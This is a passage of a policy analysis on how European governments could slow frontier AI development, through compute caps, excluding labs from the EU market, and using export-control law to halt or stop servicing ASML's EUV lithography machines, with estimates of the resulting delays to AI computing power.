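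A tougher law could apply to the company instead of the model, barring any lab that trains above the cap anywhere from selling anything in the EU. Labs would then have no incentive to make a separate European version. If the ban extended to parent companies, Google would risk its European search and advertising business by continuing to train Gemini above the cap. Europe, the Middle East and Africa bring in close to 30 per cent of Alphabet's revenue, or more than $100 billion a year. No other market measure would put as much pressure on a frontier lab. But OpenAI and Anthropic have no such parent, and if Google refused to comply, Europe would lose its main search engine and many of its cloud services. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold nearly 70 per cent of the European cloud market, according to Csernatoni.

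### What Europe is worth to the labs

European governments could also bar a lab's models from Europe without capping training compute. How much that would hurt the lab depends first on the share of its revenue that it earns there, and the published figures only give a range. About a third of Anthropic's 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026), a Chinese newswire item on the company's stock market filing. Europe's share must be smaller, since that third also includes Japan, India, Canada and other countries. To provide 20 per cent of the total, Europe would need to account for three-fifths of all non-American sales. A share between 10 and 20 per cent seems likely.

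Europe looks more important to the labs when measured by users than by revenue. ChatGPT's search function alone has 159.1 million users in the EU, more than a third of the population, and Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that these are only part of ChatGPT's European audience. Worldwide, ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026. But many users pay little or nothing. In 2025 Anthropic reported that nearly 80 per cent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, far above those countries' share of its revenue.

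Europe's importance may be changing, but the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's user numbers are growing fastest in Africa and Asia. Among business customers, Europe has kept pace. Tech.eu's *UK and Germany among countries with highest ChatGPT enterprise customers, says OpenAI* (2025) reports growth of 153 per cent in the Netherlands and 146 per cent in France, against a world average of 143 per cent. OpenAI is also bringing advertising to ChatGPT across Europe, which should generate some revenue from people who don't subscribe.

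### From lost revenue to lost time

If a lab's revenue grows *g*-fold a year and it suddenly loses a share *s*, it needs

ln(1/(1−*s*)) ÷ ln(*g*) years

to get back to where it was. With *s* = 20 per cent and *g* = 3, that is 0.223 ÷ 1.099 = 0.20 years, or about 2.4 months. As long as the growth rate stays the same, the lab remains 2.4 months behind its old path and falls no further behind.

| Share of revenue lost | Revenue doubles each year | Revenue triples each year | Revenue grows 10-fold a year |
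| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1.8 months | 1.2 months | 0.5 months |
| 20% | 3.9 months | 2.4 months | 1.2 months |
| 33% (all of Anthropic's non-US sales) | 7.0 months | 4.4 months | 2.1 months |

OpenAI's revenue is growing at a rate of roughly threefold a year. Its annualised revenue was about $20 billion at the end of 2025 and, according to the marketing firm Airefs, about $50 billion by the end of September 2026. Anthropic's grew far faster for most of the year, from $9 billion to $80 billion in ten months by Sacra's estimate. But between July and October it rose only from $65 billion to $80 billion, a rate of 2.3-fold a year. At that rate, losing a fifth of its revenue would set Anthropic back by a little over three months. Exclusion from the European market would therefore delay the labs for longer as their growth slows.

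The formula counts only current sales as a source of money for computing power, but labs also spend investors' money. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, according to Sacra. Losing a fifth of its annualised revenue would cost it $16 billion a year, which it could cover for years if investors stayed calm.

Closing the European market could delay the labs for much longer than the table suggests. Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion on compute, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). An earlier version of its filing put the figure at $518 billion and stated that the company could not cancel about 80 per cent of that, or would have to pay for it regardless of use (Dina, 2026, *'We must pay Google the difference'*). OpenAI is also losing money (Euronews,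 2026, *OpenAI reports steep losses despite quarterly revenue rise*). A lab with such fixed bills needs fast growth to keep raising money, and losing the European market could frighten lenders more than the lost sales alone would justify.

The same contracts could also shorten the delay. The lab has already reserved the chips, so it could use those that had been serving Europeans to train the next model. For a lab short of computing power, exclusion from Europe might speed up training for a few months before the lost revenue began to hurt.

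The formula also applies to one lab in isolation. If Europe excluded only OpenAI, its customers would move to Anthropic or Google, and their money would still pay for frontier training. If Europe excluded all the labs, they might buy fewer chips, but other companies could buy some of those chips instead. Epoch AI notes that the leading labs do not use much of the world's AI computing power, and that growing revenue and funding have let them increase their computing power faster than the world total has grown. If they come to hold most of the world's supply, chip production will limit their growth more than revenue does, and closing a market will delay them less.

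The ban would also be hard to enforce fully. Around 47 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 sales went through partners such as Amazon and Google, so the ban would have to cover cloud platforms too. European multinationals could buy access through their American subsidiaries. Others could download and run open-weight models, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. The American labs would lose those customers, but the ban could not withdraw model files that had already been released.

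### What companies did when Europe restricted their products

Italy showed in 2023 how quickly one country can close its market. On 30 March its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked Italian users within about a day. OpenAI restored access four weeks later. The authority needed no new legislation because the EU's general data protection law already lets national regulators ban a company from processing data.

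OpenAI made most of its changes for Europe only. It added an age check for Italians and a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data in training. It also let users everywhere switch off their chat history, but presented this as a general feature. It had released GPT-4 two weeks before the order, and nothing suggests that the dispute delayed its next model.

Many Italians bypassed the block. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky tracked more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries and found that the Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days of the block, then recovered. Over the same period, Italians made more use of tools that hide a user's location.

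Later cases mostly involved companies that held products back themselves.

| Product | Reason | What happened in Europe | Company's response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google's Bard chatbot, 2023 | Questions from the Irish data regulator | EU launch nearly four months after the US and UK | Added privacy information and controls, then launched |
| Anthropic's Claude chatbot, 2023–24 | No public order | EU launch ten months after the US and UK | Launched later |
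| Meta's Llama 3.2 image models, 2024 | Meta complained of unpredictable regulation | Licence excluded EU companies and residents | Withheld the models |
| Apple Intelligence, 2024–25 | Apple cited the EU's competition rules for digital platforms | Reached iPhones about five months after the US | Launched later |
| DeepSeek's chatbot, Italy, 2025 | Order from the data regulator | App disappeared from Italian app stores | Denied that EU law applied to it |

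None of these companies gave up training a model or made a major change to its product worldwide because of Europe. Usually they launched late in Europe, with a few adjustments. DeepSeek, which had no European business to protect, stayed out of European regulators' reach. Companies sometimes leave for longer. Google closed its news service in Spain for more than seven years rather than pay publishers under a Spanish law.

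These disputes concerned privacy notices, data and competition. A compute cap would require a lab to give up what it competes on, so the labs would have more reason to leave than any company in the table. They would also have more to lose by leaving than Google did in Spain. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) observes that the leading labs have a growing financial need to expand into every viable market.

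### The Brussels effect

EU rules sometimes change products everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect" and argued that it depends on a large market, capable regulators, strict rules, customers who cannot easily move elsewhere, and a product that is costly to make in separate versions. Phone chargers meet all these conditions. After the EU required a USB-C port, Apple put one on iPhones worldwide, because making two versions of the phone would have been inconvenient. But when the EU required Apple to allow rival app stores, it allowed them on iPhones in the EU and kept its own rules in most other places, because software can easily behave differently in different countries.

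A lab trains one large model for all its markets, so if the EU demands a safety test or better protection against theft, the lab has little reason to do the work only for Europeans. The evaluations that OpenAI and Anthropic do under the EU's Code of Practice can influence a release in any country. The Brussels effect is strongest for requirements like these, which cost little compared with training and apply to a model before anyone sells it. Such requirements could add days or weeks to every release.

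A compute cap does not meet Bradford's last condition, that making a separate product for Europe be impractical or too expensive. Training a second, smaller model costs little compared with training the frontier one, and a lab can choose which model to offer based on the customer's location. The labs would probably offer the smaller model in Europe and the frontier model elsewhere, much as Apple allowed rival app stores on iPhones in the EU but not in the US.

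Csernatoni sees the effect weakening more generally, as the EU relaxes its digital rules to attract investment and depends on American cloud services and models. That dependence also makes a threat to shut the labs out of the European market less credible. European companies are building their work around models they could not quickly replace, and Washington showed with its June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's strongest models that it can cut off access first.

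## Who in Europe can legally stop exports of chip-making machines?

Under existing law, the Dutch government could stop ASML from shipping EUV machines to Taiwan and South Korea, where chipmakers produce most of the processors and memory for frontier AI. But it could not stop shipments to the United States in the same way, because a standing EU permit covers them.

### A common list and national licences

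The main law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821*, which governs "dual-use" items, meaning goods, software and technology with both civil and military uses. Article 3 requires a licence to export anything on a common list, Annex I, from the EU. A company applies to the member state where it is established, so ASML applies in the Netherlands. One licence can cover several shipments and normally lasts up to two years. Under Article 16, the national authorities may refuse a licence, or suspend or revoke one already granted.

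EU countries share one list of controlled exports because trade policy belongs to the EU, but each government decides on licences itself because the EU treaties leave national security to member states. Deciding whether to trust a particular buyer also depends on foreign policy and intelligence.

Chip-making machines that are not on the list can still need a licence under three articles. Article 4, the "catch-all" clause, applies when the authorities tell an exporter that an item may be intended for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or as a part for illegally exported military goods. Article 9 lets a member state ban or license unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. Article 10 then lets other member states require licences for the same items.

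The Netherlands used Article 9 to control DUV immersion machines in 2023. Dutch law lets a minister do this by ministerial rule, without a vote in parliament. The minister signed the *Regeling geavanceerde productieapparatuur voor halfgeleiders* (Staatscourant, 2023) in June, and it took effect ten weeks later. An extension to older machines took effect the day after its announcement, according to *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (Dutch government, 2024).

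### What the Wassenaar Arrangement does

Many of the common list's entries come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that agree on which weapons and dual-use goods to control. The arrangement is not a treaty, and each member makes its own licensing decisions, so it would not prevent the Dutch from refusing a licence. But adding an item to its lists requires consensus among the members, including Russia. CSIS, a Washington think tank, estimates in *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* that an addition can take up to three years even in favourable conditions.

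The lithography entries show how much depends on the wording. The older entry covers every machine with a wavelength below 193 nanometres, which includes EUV. It also covers machines with longer wavelengths if they can print features of 45 nanometres or less, calculated with the Rayleigh formula and a k₁ of 0.35. For a DUV immersion machine, this gives:

0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35 = 50 nanometres

So the entry did not cover any DUV immersion machines. The Dutch rule of 2023 set k₁ at 0.25, which gives these machines a calculated resolution of 36 nanometres, and covered those that also align successive layers to within 1.5 nanometres.

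In May 2025 the member states told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) then added the Dutch DUV entry to the common list. The University of Liège's *Publication of the updated Annex I to Regulation 2021/821 for 2025* explains that the update covered risks on which the international groups could not reach unanimous agreement. The EU could therefore act without Russia's agreement, although it still needed the support of all 27 members. Older DUV immersion machines, with an alignment error between 1.5 and 2.4 nanometres, stayed on the Dutch national list.

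### Why Taiwan needs a licence and Arizona does not

The EU has issued a general permit, EU001, for exports to Australia, Canada, Iceland, Japan, New Zealand, Norway, Switzerland, Liechtenstein, the United Kingdom and the United States. It covers lithography machines and everything else on the common list except some especially sensitive items. An exporter only has to notify its national authorities that it is using the permit and mention it in the customs declaration.

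Taiwan and South Korea are not on the list of destinations, so ASML needs a Dutch licence to send an EUV machine to TSMC in Taiwan or SK Hynix in South Korea, but not to TSMC's factory in Arizona.

| Export | Permit needed | Could The Hague stop it at once? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EUV or newer DUV immersion machine to Taiwan or South Korea | Dutch licence | Yes |
| EUV or newer DUV immersion machine to the US or Japan | EU001 | No |
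| Older DUV immersion machine to any country outside the EU | Dutch licence under the national list | Yes |
| Any of these machines to a factory in Ireland or Germany | None, since it stays in the EU | No |

In the third row, an older DUV machine oddly needs a licence for export to Arizona while an EUV machine does not, unless the Dutch have issued a general permit of their own. The Netherlands cannot fix this by putting EUV on its national list, because Article 9 applies only to items that are not on the common list. The Netherlands gave up its own say over sales of DUV machines to the United States by having its controls on them copied into the common list.

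The Commission could close the gap by removing items or destinations from EU001, which Article 17 lets it do by delegated act unless Parliament or the member states object. Removing lithography machines would affect few companies besides ASML. Removing the United States would affect every European exporter of dual-use goods to America, but the Commission could use the regulation's urgent procedure, which covers only destinations. In either case, ASML would need Dutch licences, which the Dutch government could refuse. The member states could also agree unanimously on sanctions, or pass a new regulation.

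EU001 does not apply if the authorities inform the exporter that an item may be intended for use in connection with weapons of mass destruction. The US government interpreted such uses very broadly in 2022, when it told Americans that helping China make advanced chips could amount to supporting them. CSIS reports that allied governments do not share this interpretation. The Dutch government could use this exception to stop exports to Arizona only if it adopted a similar interpretation and applied it to factories in the United States.

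A government could also attach conditions to a licence instead of refusing it. The Dutch government might let TSMC have a new machine only if TSMC promised not to make AI chips with it. TSMC could then make phone processors on the new machine and move AI chip production to its older machines. A condition on all of TSMC's output would be harder to get around, but Dutch officials could enforce it only by withholding later licences.

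In 2019 Japan restricted chipmaking supplies to an ally, South Korea, by requiring individual licences for certain chemicals. According to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS, Japanese firms moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries. ASML could not move EUV assembly as easily, but EU001 covers technology as well as machines, so the company could send designs to its American subsidiaries without an individual Dutch licence.

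### Repairs, spare parts and software

Machines already in Taiwan need parts, software and engineers, and the Dutch government has more control over the parts than over the other two. The common list includes "specially designed components and accessories" for lithography machines, so ASML needs a licence to send a replacement EUV mirror from Veldhoven to Taiwan. It does not need an EU licence for parts that it keeps in Taiwan or ships from its subsidiary in San Diego.

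Sending controlled software or technical information electronically counts as an export, and so does describing the technology over the phone. But the list exempts the minimum software and information needed to install, operate, maintain or repair a machine whose export the authorities have approved. Article 8 of the dual-use regulation controls technical assistance only for the uses named in Article 4, and has a similar exemption. So ASML's engineers could probably go on repairing TSMC's machines during a halt, as long as they had the parts.

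The Dutch have gone further for older DUV machines. The Dutch government told parliament that its 2024 extension also covered services, including specific spare parts. The November 2025 version of the national list, *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken van 20 november 2025* (Staatscourant, 2025), includes equipment that raises a DUV immersion machine's output by 1 per cent or more. The government could therefore refuse many upgrades immediately. Stopping routine repairs of EUV machines would probably need a new rule, and ASML could argue that such a rule conflicts with the exemptions in EU law.

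### Germany's power over Zeiss and Trumpf

Germany licenses exports by German companies. Zeiss or Trumpf would need a German licence to send controlled parts directly to Taiwan. But they supply mirrors and lasers to ASML in the Netherlands, and a delivery within the EU is not an export.

Article 11 lets a member state require a licence to send goods to another member state if the goods will later leave the EU. It does not apply if a company in the second country will first process them into something new. ASML builds the German mirrors and lasers into a machine, so Germany probably could not use this article.

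Germany might also be able to restrict Zeiss's sales to ASML, which cannot build EUV machines without Zeiss. Germany's Foreign Trade and Payments Act lets the economics ministry, with the agreement of the foreign and finance ministries, restrict an individual transaction to avert a danger to security. The order lapses after six months unless the government turns it into a regulation. EU law on the free movement of goods would allow the restriction only on grounds such as public security, and the Commission could take Germany to court. If the order survived, it would affect ASML's sales to the United States as well as Taiwan.

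Germany has little power over exports of finished machines. For a machine in Veldhoven, the German government could only ask the Dutch government to refuse the licence. But if ASML applied for an individual licence to send parts stored in Germany to Taiwan, the German government would have ten working days to object, and its objection would bind the Dutch.

### Is slowing AI a lawful reason?

Article 15 requires governments to weigh "all relevant considerations" when they decide on a licence, including foreign and security policy and how the buyer intends to use the goods. The explanation attached to the 2023 Dutch rule is mainly that advanced chips can contribute to high-end military systems and weapons of mass destruction, but it also refers more vaguely to other long-term effects on the security of the Netherlands and its allies.

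To refuse a licence in order to slow AI, the Dutch government would have to show that frontier models endanger public security. It could cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, or the risk that models help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Protecting jobs or helping European developers catch up would not be enough, because EU judges do not accept purely economic aims as grounds of public security.

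The EU's Court of Justice has given governments considerable room to restrict exports for security reasons. In *Werner*, a 1995 case about a German furnace bound for Libya, it held that a state may refuse an export licence to avoid a serious disturbance of its foreign relations that could affect its security. That reasoning would poorly support a Dutch halt on exports to Taiwan and South Korea, because the halt would disturb Dutch relations with friendly countries. The Dutch government would need to justify the halt by the danger from AI instead.

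ASML would probably dispute the link between its machines and the danger from frontier AI. The same machine prints chips for phones, cars and hospital equipment, and nobody can tell in advance which chips will train a dangerous model. A judge would ask whether a narrower measure could achieve the same aim and whether the government pursued that aim consistently. The government would have difficulty showing consistency while the Commission is trying to expand Europe's own AI computing capacity.

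ASML could file an objection with the licensing authority and then go to court, and could ask a judge to suspend the decision while the case is pending. A Dutch court could also refer questions to the Court of Justice, which often takes more than a year to answer. Suspending a refusal would not by itself give ASML a licence, so it might be unable to export the machines during that time. If the government revoked an existing licence, a suspension could let deliveries resume.

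Dutch courts can be reluctant to make such decisions. In October 2025 the Supreme Court ordered the government to reassess its permit for exports of F-35 fighter jet parts to Israel, but left the outcome to the minister. Even if ASML lost, it could seek compensation under a Dutch rule for companies that bear a disproportionate share of the cost of a lawful decision. Its claim could be very large because it sells so much abroad.

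### The security exception in world trade law

Taiwan and South Korea could complain to the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose rules generally forbid export bans. Article XXI of its main agreement on goods, the GATT, makes an exception for action that a government considers necessary for its essential security interests. The exception covers only certain situations, such as trade that supplies a military establishment or a "war or other emergency in international relations".

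In 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel held that governments cannot simply declare such an emergency, which it described as armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability surrounding a state. A possible future danger from AI does not obviously qualify. The Dutch could also invoke the GATT's exception for measures necessary to protect human life or health, but they would have to show that the ban was necessary and did not discriminate arbitrarily. That would be difficult if they refused machines to Taiwan while allowing the same ones to go to Arizona.

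A WTO challenge would not stop the measure quickly. South Korea challenged Japan's export controls on chemicals in 2019 and dropped the case in 2023 without a ruling. Since the end of 2019, the WTO's appeal court has had too few judges to hear cases, so a government that loses can block a final decision by appealing.

### What happened when the Dutch took control of Nexperia

The Netherlands has recently intervened in a chip company by other means. Nexperia, based in Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in large numbers. On 30 September 2025 the economics minister invoked the Goods Availability Act, a 1952 law meant to secure essential supplies in an emergency. Evertiq's *Netherlands lifts control of Nexperia after talks with China* (2025) reports that no government had used the law this way before, and that the minister acted over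 allegations that Nexperia's chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, was trying to transfer assets and technology to a foreign entity.

The order was meant to last one year. *Dutch government lifts controls on Nexperia* (Saha, 2025) reports that, under the order, the company needed the government's approval to move parts of its business, dismiss executives or take major strategic decisions. The day after the minister issued it, members of Nexperia's board went to the Enterprise Chamber, a court in Amsterdam that handles company disputes. According to the law firm CMS, the court suspended Zhang that day and put Wingtech's shares under administration. It acted under company law, independently of the minister's order.

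China retaliated within days by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which package most of its chips. Car factories ran short of parts, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. On 19 November, after talks with Beijing, the Dutch government suspended its order, but the court's measures remained in place. In February 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered an investigation and kept Zhang suspended, AP reported. Wingtech had still not recovered control, and Nexperia said that restoring its full supply chain depended on cooperation from its Chinese units.

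The minister took control of major decisions overnight but gave it up seven weeks later, under pressure from a country that handled one step of production. ASML also depends on foreign suppliers, including its own subsidiary in San Diego, so Washington could put similar pressure on the Netherlands in a dispute.

The Goods Availability Act is meant to keep goods available, so it would be a strange basis for an export halt. It might be more useful for stopping ASML from moving production or know-how abroad to escape a halt. The Dutch government would then have to persuade a court that keeping ASML's technology in the country protected essential supplies.

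### What the Chips Act 2.0 would add

In June 2026 the Commission proposed a new Chips Act that would give it some power over chip orders in a crisis. The EU institutions aim to adopt it in the second quarter of 2027. According to *When Chips Run Short* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, a crisis would require a serious disruption that causes significant shortages of chips or their materials, and those shortages would have to seriously harm critical sectors such as energy, health or defence. The Commission would need "concrete and reliable evidence" before proposing to declare a crisis. The member states would then decide by qualified majority whether to declare it, for up to 12 months at a time.

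During a crisis, the Commission could require certain companies to fill orders from critical sectors first, even if this meant breaking other contracts. This power applied to companies that had obtained a special status under the Act or had accepted the obligation in return for public money. A company that refused could face a penalty of up to 1.5 per cent of its daily turnover for each working day of refusal.

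The proposal would give the Commission little control over where ASML sends its chip-making machines, and no general power to stop their export. As Freshfields describes it, the definition of products that the Commission could prioritise covers chips, intermediate products and materials, but does not mention chip-making machines. The Commission's power over chip supply would also be limited. If AI companies bought so much memory that European hospitals could not get enough for their equipment, the Commission could tell a subsidised factory in Germany to supply the hospitals first, but it could not give the same order to SK Hynix in South Korea, where the memory for AI chips comes from.

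## How soon would a halt in machine exports reduce AI computing power?

A halt in deliveries of new EUV machines would take about a year to reduce the supply of AI chips, because chipmakers would keep the machines they have and would still be installing the latest arrivals. If ASML also stopped maintaining those machines, production could start to fall within months, though nobody knows how fast it would fall.

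Suppose the halt begins on 1 January 2027 and covers every destination, so the Commission has also removed lithography machines from the general permit EU001. If the United States were exempt, ASML could send the machines to American factories instead. Those factories might not have room for them, and a new factory takes two to three years to build, so even a partial halt would cause some delay.

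### How many machines a gigawatt of AI needs

The industry measures AI data centres by the electricity they can draw. Patel, chief executive of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, worked out in a March 2026 interview how many EUV machines it takes to make one gigawatt of AI chips a year. A gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips needs about 55,000 wafers of 3-nanometre chips, 6,000 wafers of 5-nanometre chips and 170,000 wafers of memory. Each 3-nanometre wafer goes through an EUV machine about 20 times, which makes 1.1 million exposures. The other wafers bring the total to roughly 2 million. A machine that handles 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 per cent of the time can do:

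75 × 0.9 × 8,760 hours = about 590,000 exposures a year

Making enough chips for a gigawatt of data centre capacity each year takes about three and a half machines. Together, those machines cost around $1.2 billion, while a gigawatt data centre with its chips costs about $50 billion.

The machines' speed is the least certain number in this estimate. ASML's current model can process 230 wafers an hour, according to the *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), so one machine would almost be enough to make a gigawatt of AI chips a year. But Chen, in *Estimating EUV Production Wafer Throughput in 2026*, infers from a company filing that machines in factories process fewer than about 50 wafers an hour, possibly because difficult layers need more light. A gigawatt would then take nearly six machines. On Patel's figure, which lies between the two, the world's roughly 300 EUV machines could make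 86 gigawatts of AI chips a year if they made nothing else.

### If only new deliveries stopped

ASML assembles each EUV machine in Veldhoven, takes it apart and flies it to the customer, where engineers rebuild and test it. Patel says this takes many months. The first wafers then spend up to six months in the factory, so a machine that arrives in January adds little to the supply of finished chips before the following year. Throughout 2027, chipmakers would still be gaining capacity from the machines delivered in 2026.

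Buyers often reduce the effect of an announced ban by ordering early. Dylan reports that China's share of ASML's DUV immersion sales rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 45 per cent in 2023, the year the Netherlands introduced controls on those machines. Chipmakers could hardly do the same with EUV machines in 2027, because ASML already has more orders than it can fill.

A simple model shows how much a halt could matter. Let the world's stock of AI chips be 1 at the start, measured in computing power, and let factories produce 1 a year, enough to double the stock in twelve months. This is close to the real position. Computing power for AI has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year, and a stock that grows this fast has a production rate of ln(3.3), or 1.2 times the stock, per year. If production grows *g*-fold a year and no chips retire, the stock after *t* years is:

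1 + (*g*^*t* − 1) ÷ ln(*g*)

Chip designers would keep improving their products during a halt. Nvidia's Blackwell chips of 2024 do about three times as many 16-bit operations per piece of silicon as its A100 of 2020, an increase of about 30% a year. Newer chips also gain performance from lower precision and faster connections, so the third row of the table assumes performance per wafer grows 40% a year.

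| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Production keeps growing 3.3-fold a year | 2.9 | 9.3 | 30.3 |
| Production stays frozen | 2.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Number of wafers stays frozen, chips improve | 2.2 | 3.9 | 6.2 |

If chips improve but the number of wafers stays fixed, the stock of AI computing power reaches 6.2 after three years. Without a halt, it would reach that level in about 20 months, so the halt seems to cause a delay of 16 months.

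That is probably too much, because new lithography machines produced only part of the recent growth. Better chips also contributed, as did chipmakers moving capacity from phones and computers to AI, and a halt would not stop either.

Counting EUV machines gives a more realistic estimate. Suppose 300 are in production in 2027 and each new one starts producing the year after delivery. ASML plans to deliver about 85 in 2027. It was investigating an increase to about 110 in 2028 and now wants to go beyond that, but the table uses 110 for both 2028 and 2029. Suppose also that AI keeps the same share of all wafers and that performance per wafer again grows 1.4-fold a year.

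| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EUV machines in production without a halt | 300 | 385 | 495 | 605 |
| EUV machines in production after a halt | 300 | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Capacity lost | None | 22% | 39% | 50% |
| Delay to the stock of AI computing power by year's end | None | 2 months | 6 months | 9 months |

New machines are faster than old ones, which increases the effect of losing them. Patel says EUV machines have more than doubled in capability since the early models. ASML plans to introduce a version in 2027 that handles 260 wafers an hour, and MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* mentions a stronger light source that should allow about 330 by 2031. If each new machine did twice the work of an average installed one, the delays would be about 4 months at the end of 2028, 8 or 9 months at the end of 2029, and 13 months by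 the end of 2030.

The delay would also depend on how long the halt lasted. ASML could keep building machines during the halt and store them. If the government lifted the halt after a year, chipmakers could receive a year's output at once. The main limit would then be how many machines their engineers could install at a time.

### Where else AI chips could come from

A halt would probably hurt AI less than phones, cars and laptops, although the 2030 estimate assumes it would hurt them all equally. AI companies can pay more for a wafer than most other customers, so chipmakers would have good reason to give them a larger share.

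How much capacity is left to move is disputed. Patel argues that there is almost none, because Nvidia is already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. But Patel's other figures suggest there is more. American data centres are attracting nearly $1 trillion of investment in 2026, enough for about 20 gigawatts at $50 billion per gigawatt. Making the chips for them would take 70 EUV machines at three and a half per gigawatt, or roughly a quarter of those installed. Even at Chen's slower speed, it would take less than half.

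If AI chips account for a quarter of the machines' use, chipmakers could keep AI chip production on schedule for some time after a halt by making fewer chips for other products. In 2028, AI chips would have used 96 of the planned 385 machines. With a halt, chipmakers would have only 300 machines, and using 96 of them for AI would mean cutting production of other chips by 9 per cent from its 2027 level. By 2030, the cut would be about a third. Phones and computers would become more expensive, and their makers would press governments to end the halt.

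Memory may be scarcer than processors. Chipmakers need 170,000 wafers of it per gigawatt, and in early 2026, 51 per cent of ASML's shipments were for memory production (vasudev-gm, 2026, *ASML Plans 60 Plus EUV Systems in 2026 as Memory Expansion Accelerates*). CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* notes that the supply crunch is broadly expected to last well into the 2030s. Because factories are already full, a halt would reduce the industry's sales from the date the missing machines would have started work.

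Losing new machines would hurt TSMC too. Lapedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* cites an estimate by the investment bank TD Cowen that TSMC will get 38 EUV machines in 2027, when it wants about 45. At three and a half machines per gigawatt, those 38 could make about 11 gigawatts of AI chips a year. TSMC is also converting some of its older 28-nanometre production to 3 nanometres. This frees factory space without a new building, but TSMC still needs EUV machines to fill it.

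Upgrades to existing machines could make up for some of the lost deliveries. In 2025 ASML upgraded a significant number of EUV machines at customers' factories, and its finance chief, Roger Dassen, describes upgrades as a quick way to add capacity without more floor space. Raising the output of 300 machines by 10 per cent would add as much capacity as 30 new machines, more than a third of the deliveries planned for 2027. A government that wanted to freeze production would therefore have to stop upgrades as well.

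Chipmakers could also make AI chips on older DUV machines, which can produce 7-nanometre chips through multiple patterning. Patel thinks this might happen if computing power became scarce enough, but expects the chips to be much worse than their raw speed suggests. Frontier models run on many chips at once, and data moves at tens of terabytes a second within a chip but only about one terabyte a second between chips. With less computing power on each chip, more data has to move between chips. A halt that also covered DUV machines would limit this option, although chipmakers could buy some DUV machines from Nikon.

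Keeping old AI chips in use for longer would make little difference at first. Because the total stock has grown 3.3-fold a year, chips more than four years old provide less than 1 per cent of its computing power. They would provide a larger share after several years without growth.

Labs' algorithms would still improve during a halt. In the machine-count estimate, the stock at the end of 2029 is 24 per cent smaller than it would have been without the halt. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, about three months of algorithmic progress would make up for that.

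### If ASML stopped servicing the machines

A government could reduce production faster and further by cutting off service, parts and software than by halting machine exports. Existing rules probably let engineers continue repairs, so the government would need new legislation to stop all service.

Chipmakers depend heavily on that service. ASML has around 10,000 customer support employees, who work in shifts to keep machines running day and night. But almost all the evidence on what happens without them comes from predictions about DUV machines in China.

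A Reuters explainer carried by BusinessLIVE (2024) quotes the technology analyst Paul Triolo, who expected a decline over weeks or months. Chinese engineers could repair some parts, replace others or take them from spare machines, but had no known alternative for the specialised lenses and lasers. The article notes that nobody had tried to run an advanced machine without ASML's help. Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that the Chinese machines might stop working by 2025 without maintenance and parts. That prediction was never properly tested because, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports, the Netherlands and Japan still allow their companies to service advanced Chinese factories.

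ChinaTalk cites some experts who think all the machines would be unusable within a year of losing service, but doubts that factories would stop so quickly. ASML hires most of its Chinese service engineers locally, and chipmakers could pay them more to stay. Replacement parts would be a bigger problem, though unauthorised suppliers already sell some of them. Asia Times quotes Zhang Guobin, who runs the Chinese electronics site Eetrend, as saying machines without their maker's support would suffer a "chronic death".

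TSMC would have some advantages over Chinese chipmakers. It has decades of experience with ASML's machines and could take some apart for spares. Some parts are also made outside Europe. ASML builds part of the light source in San Diego, and in Connecticut, according to Patel, it makes the stage that moves the mask. Some service staff work outside Europe too. ASML's *Our business strategy*, for example, describes the work of an EUV support engineer in Arizona. So unless the US government joined the halt, American parts and engineers could keep some machines running.

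However, EUV machines are much harder to maintain than the DUV machines in China, and only ASML has experience making all their parts work together.

The evidence does not support a single rate of decline, so the next table shows three, all on the assumption that new deliveries also stop and performance per wafer grows 1.4-fold a year. As before, the stock of AI computing power starts at 1.

| Working capacity of installed machines | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
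| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falls by a fifth each year | 2.1 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Halves each year | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Falls steadily to zero in the first year | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

In the middle case, the stock is 3 months behind the planned deliveries after one year, 10 months behind after two and 20 months behind after three. In the last case, it is 6 months behind after one year and falls another year behind every year after that, because no new chips arrive. Wafers already in the factory would delay these effects by up to half a year, and stockpiled parts could delay them further.

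Even in the worst case, the labs would have more computing power than when the halt began. They could continue to train models, but they could not count on having far more computing power for each generation than for the last.

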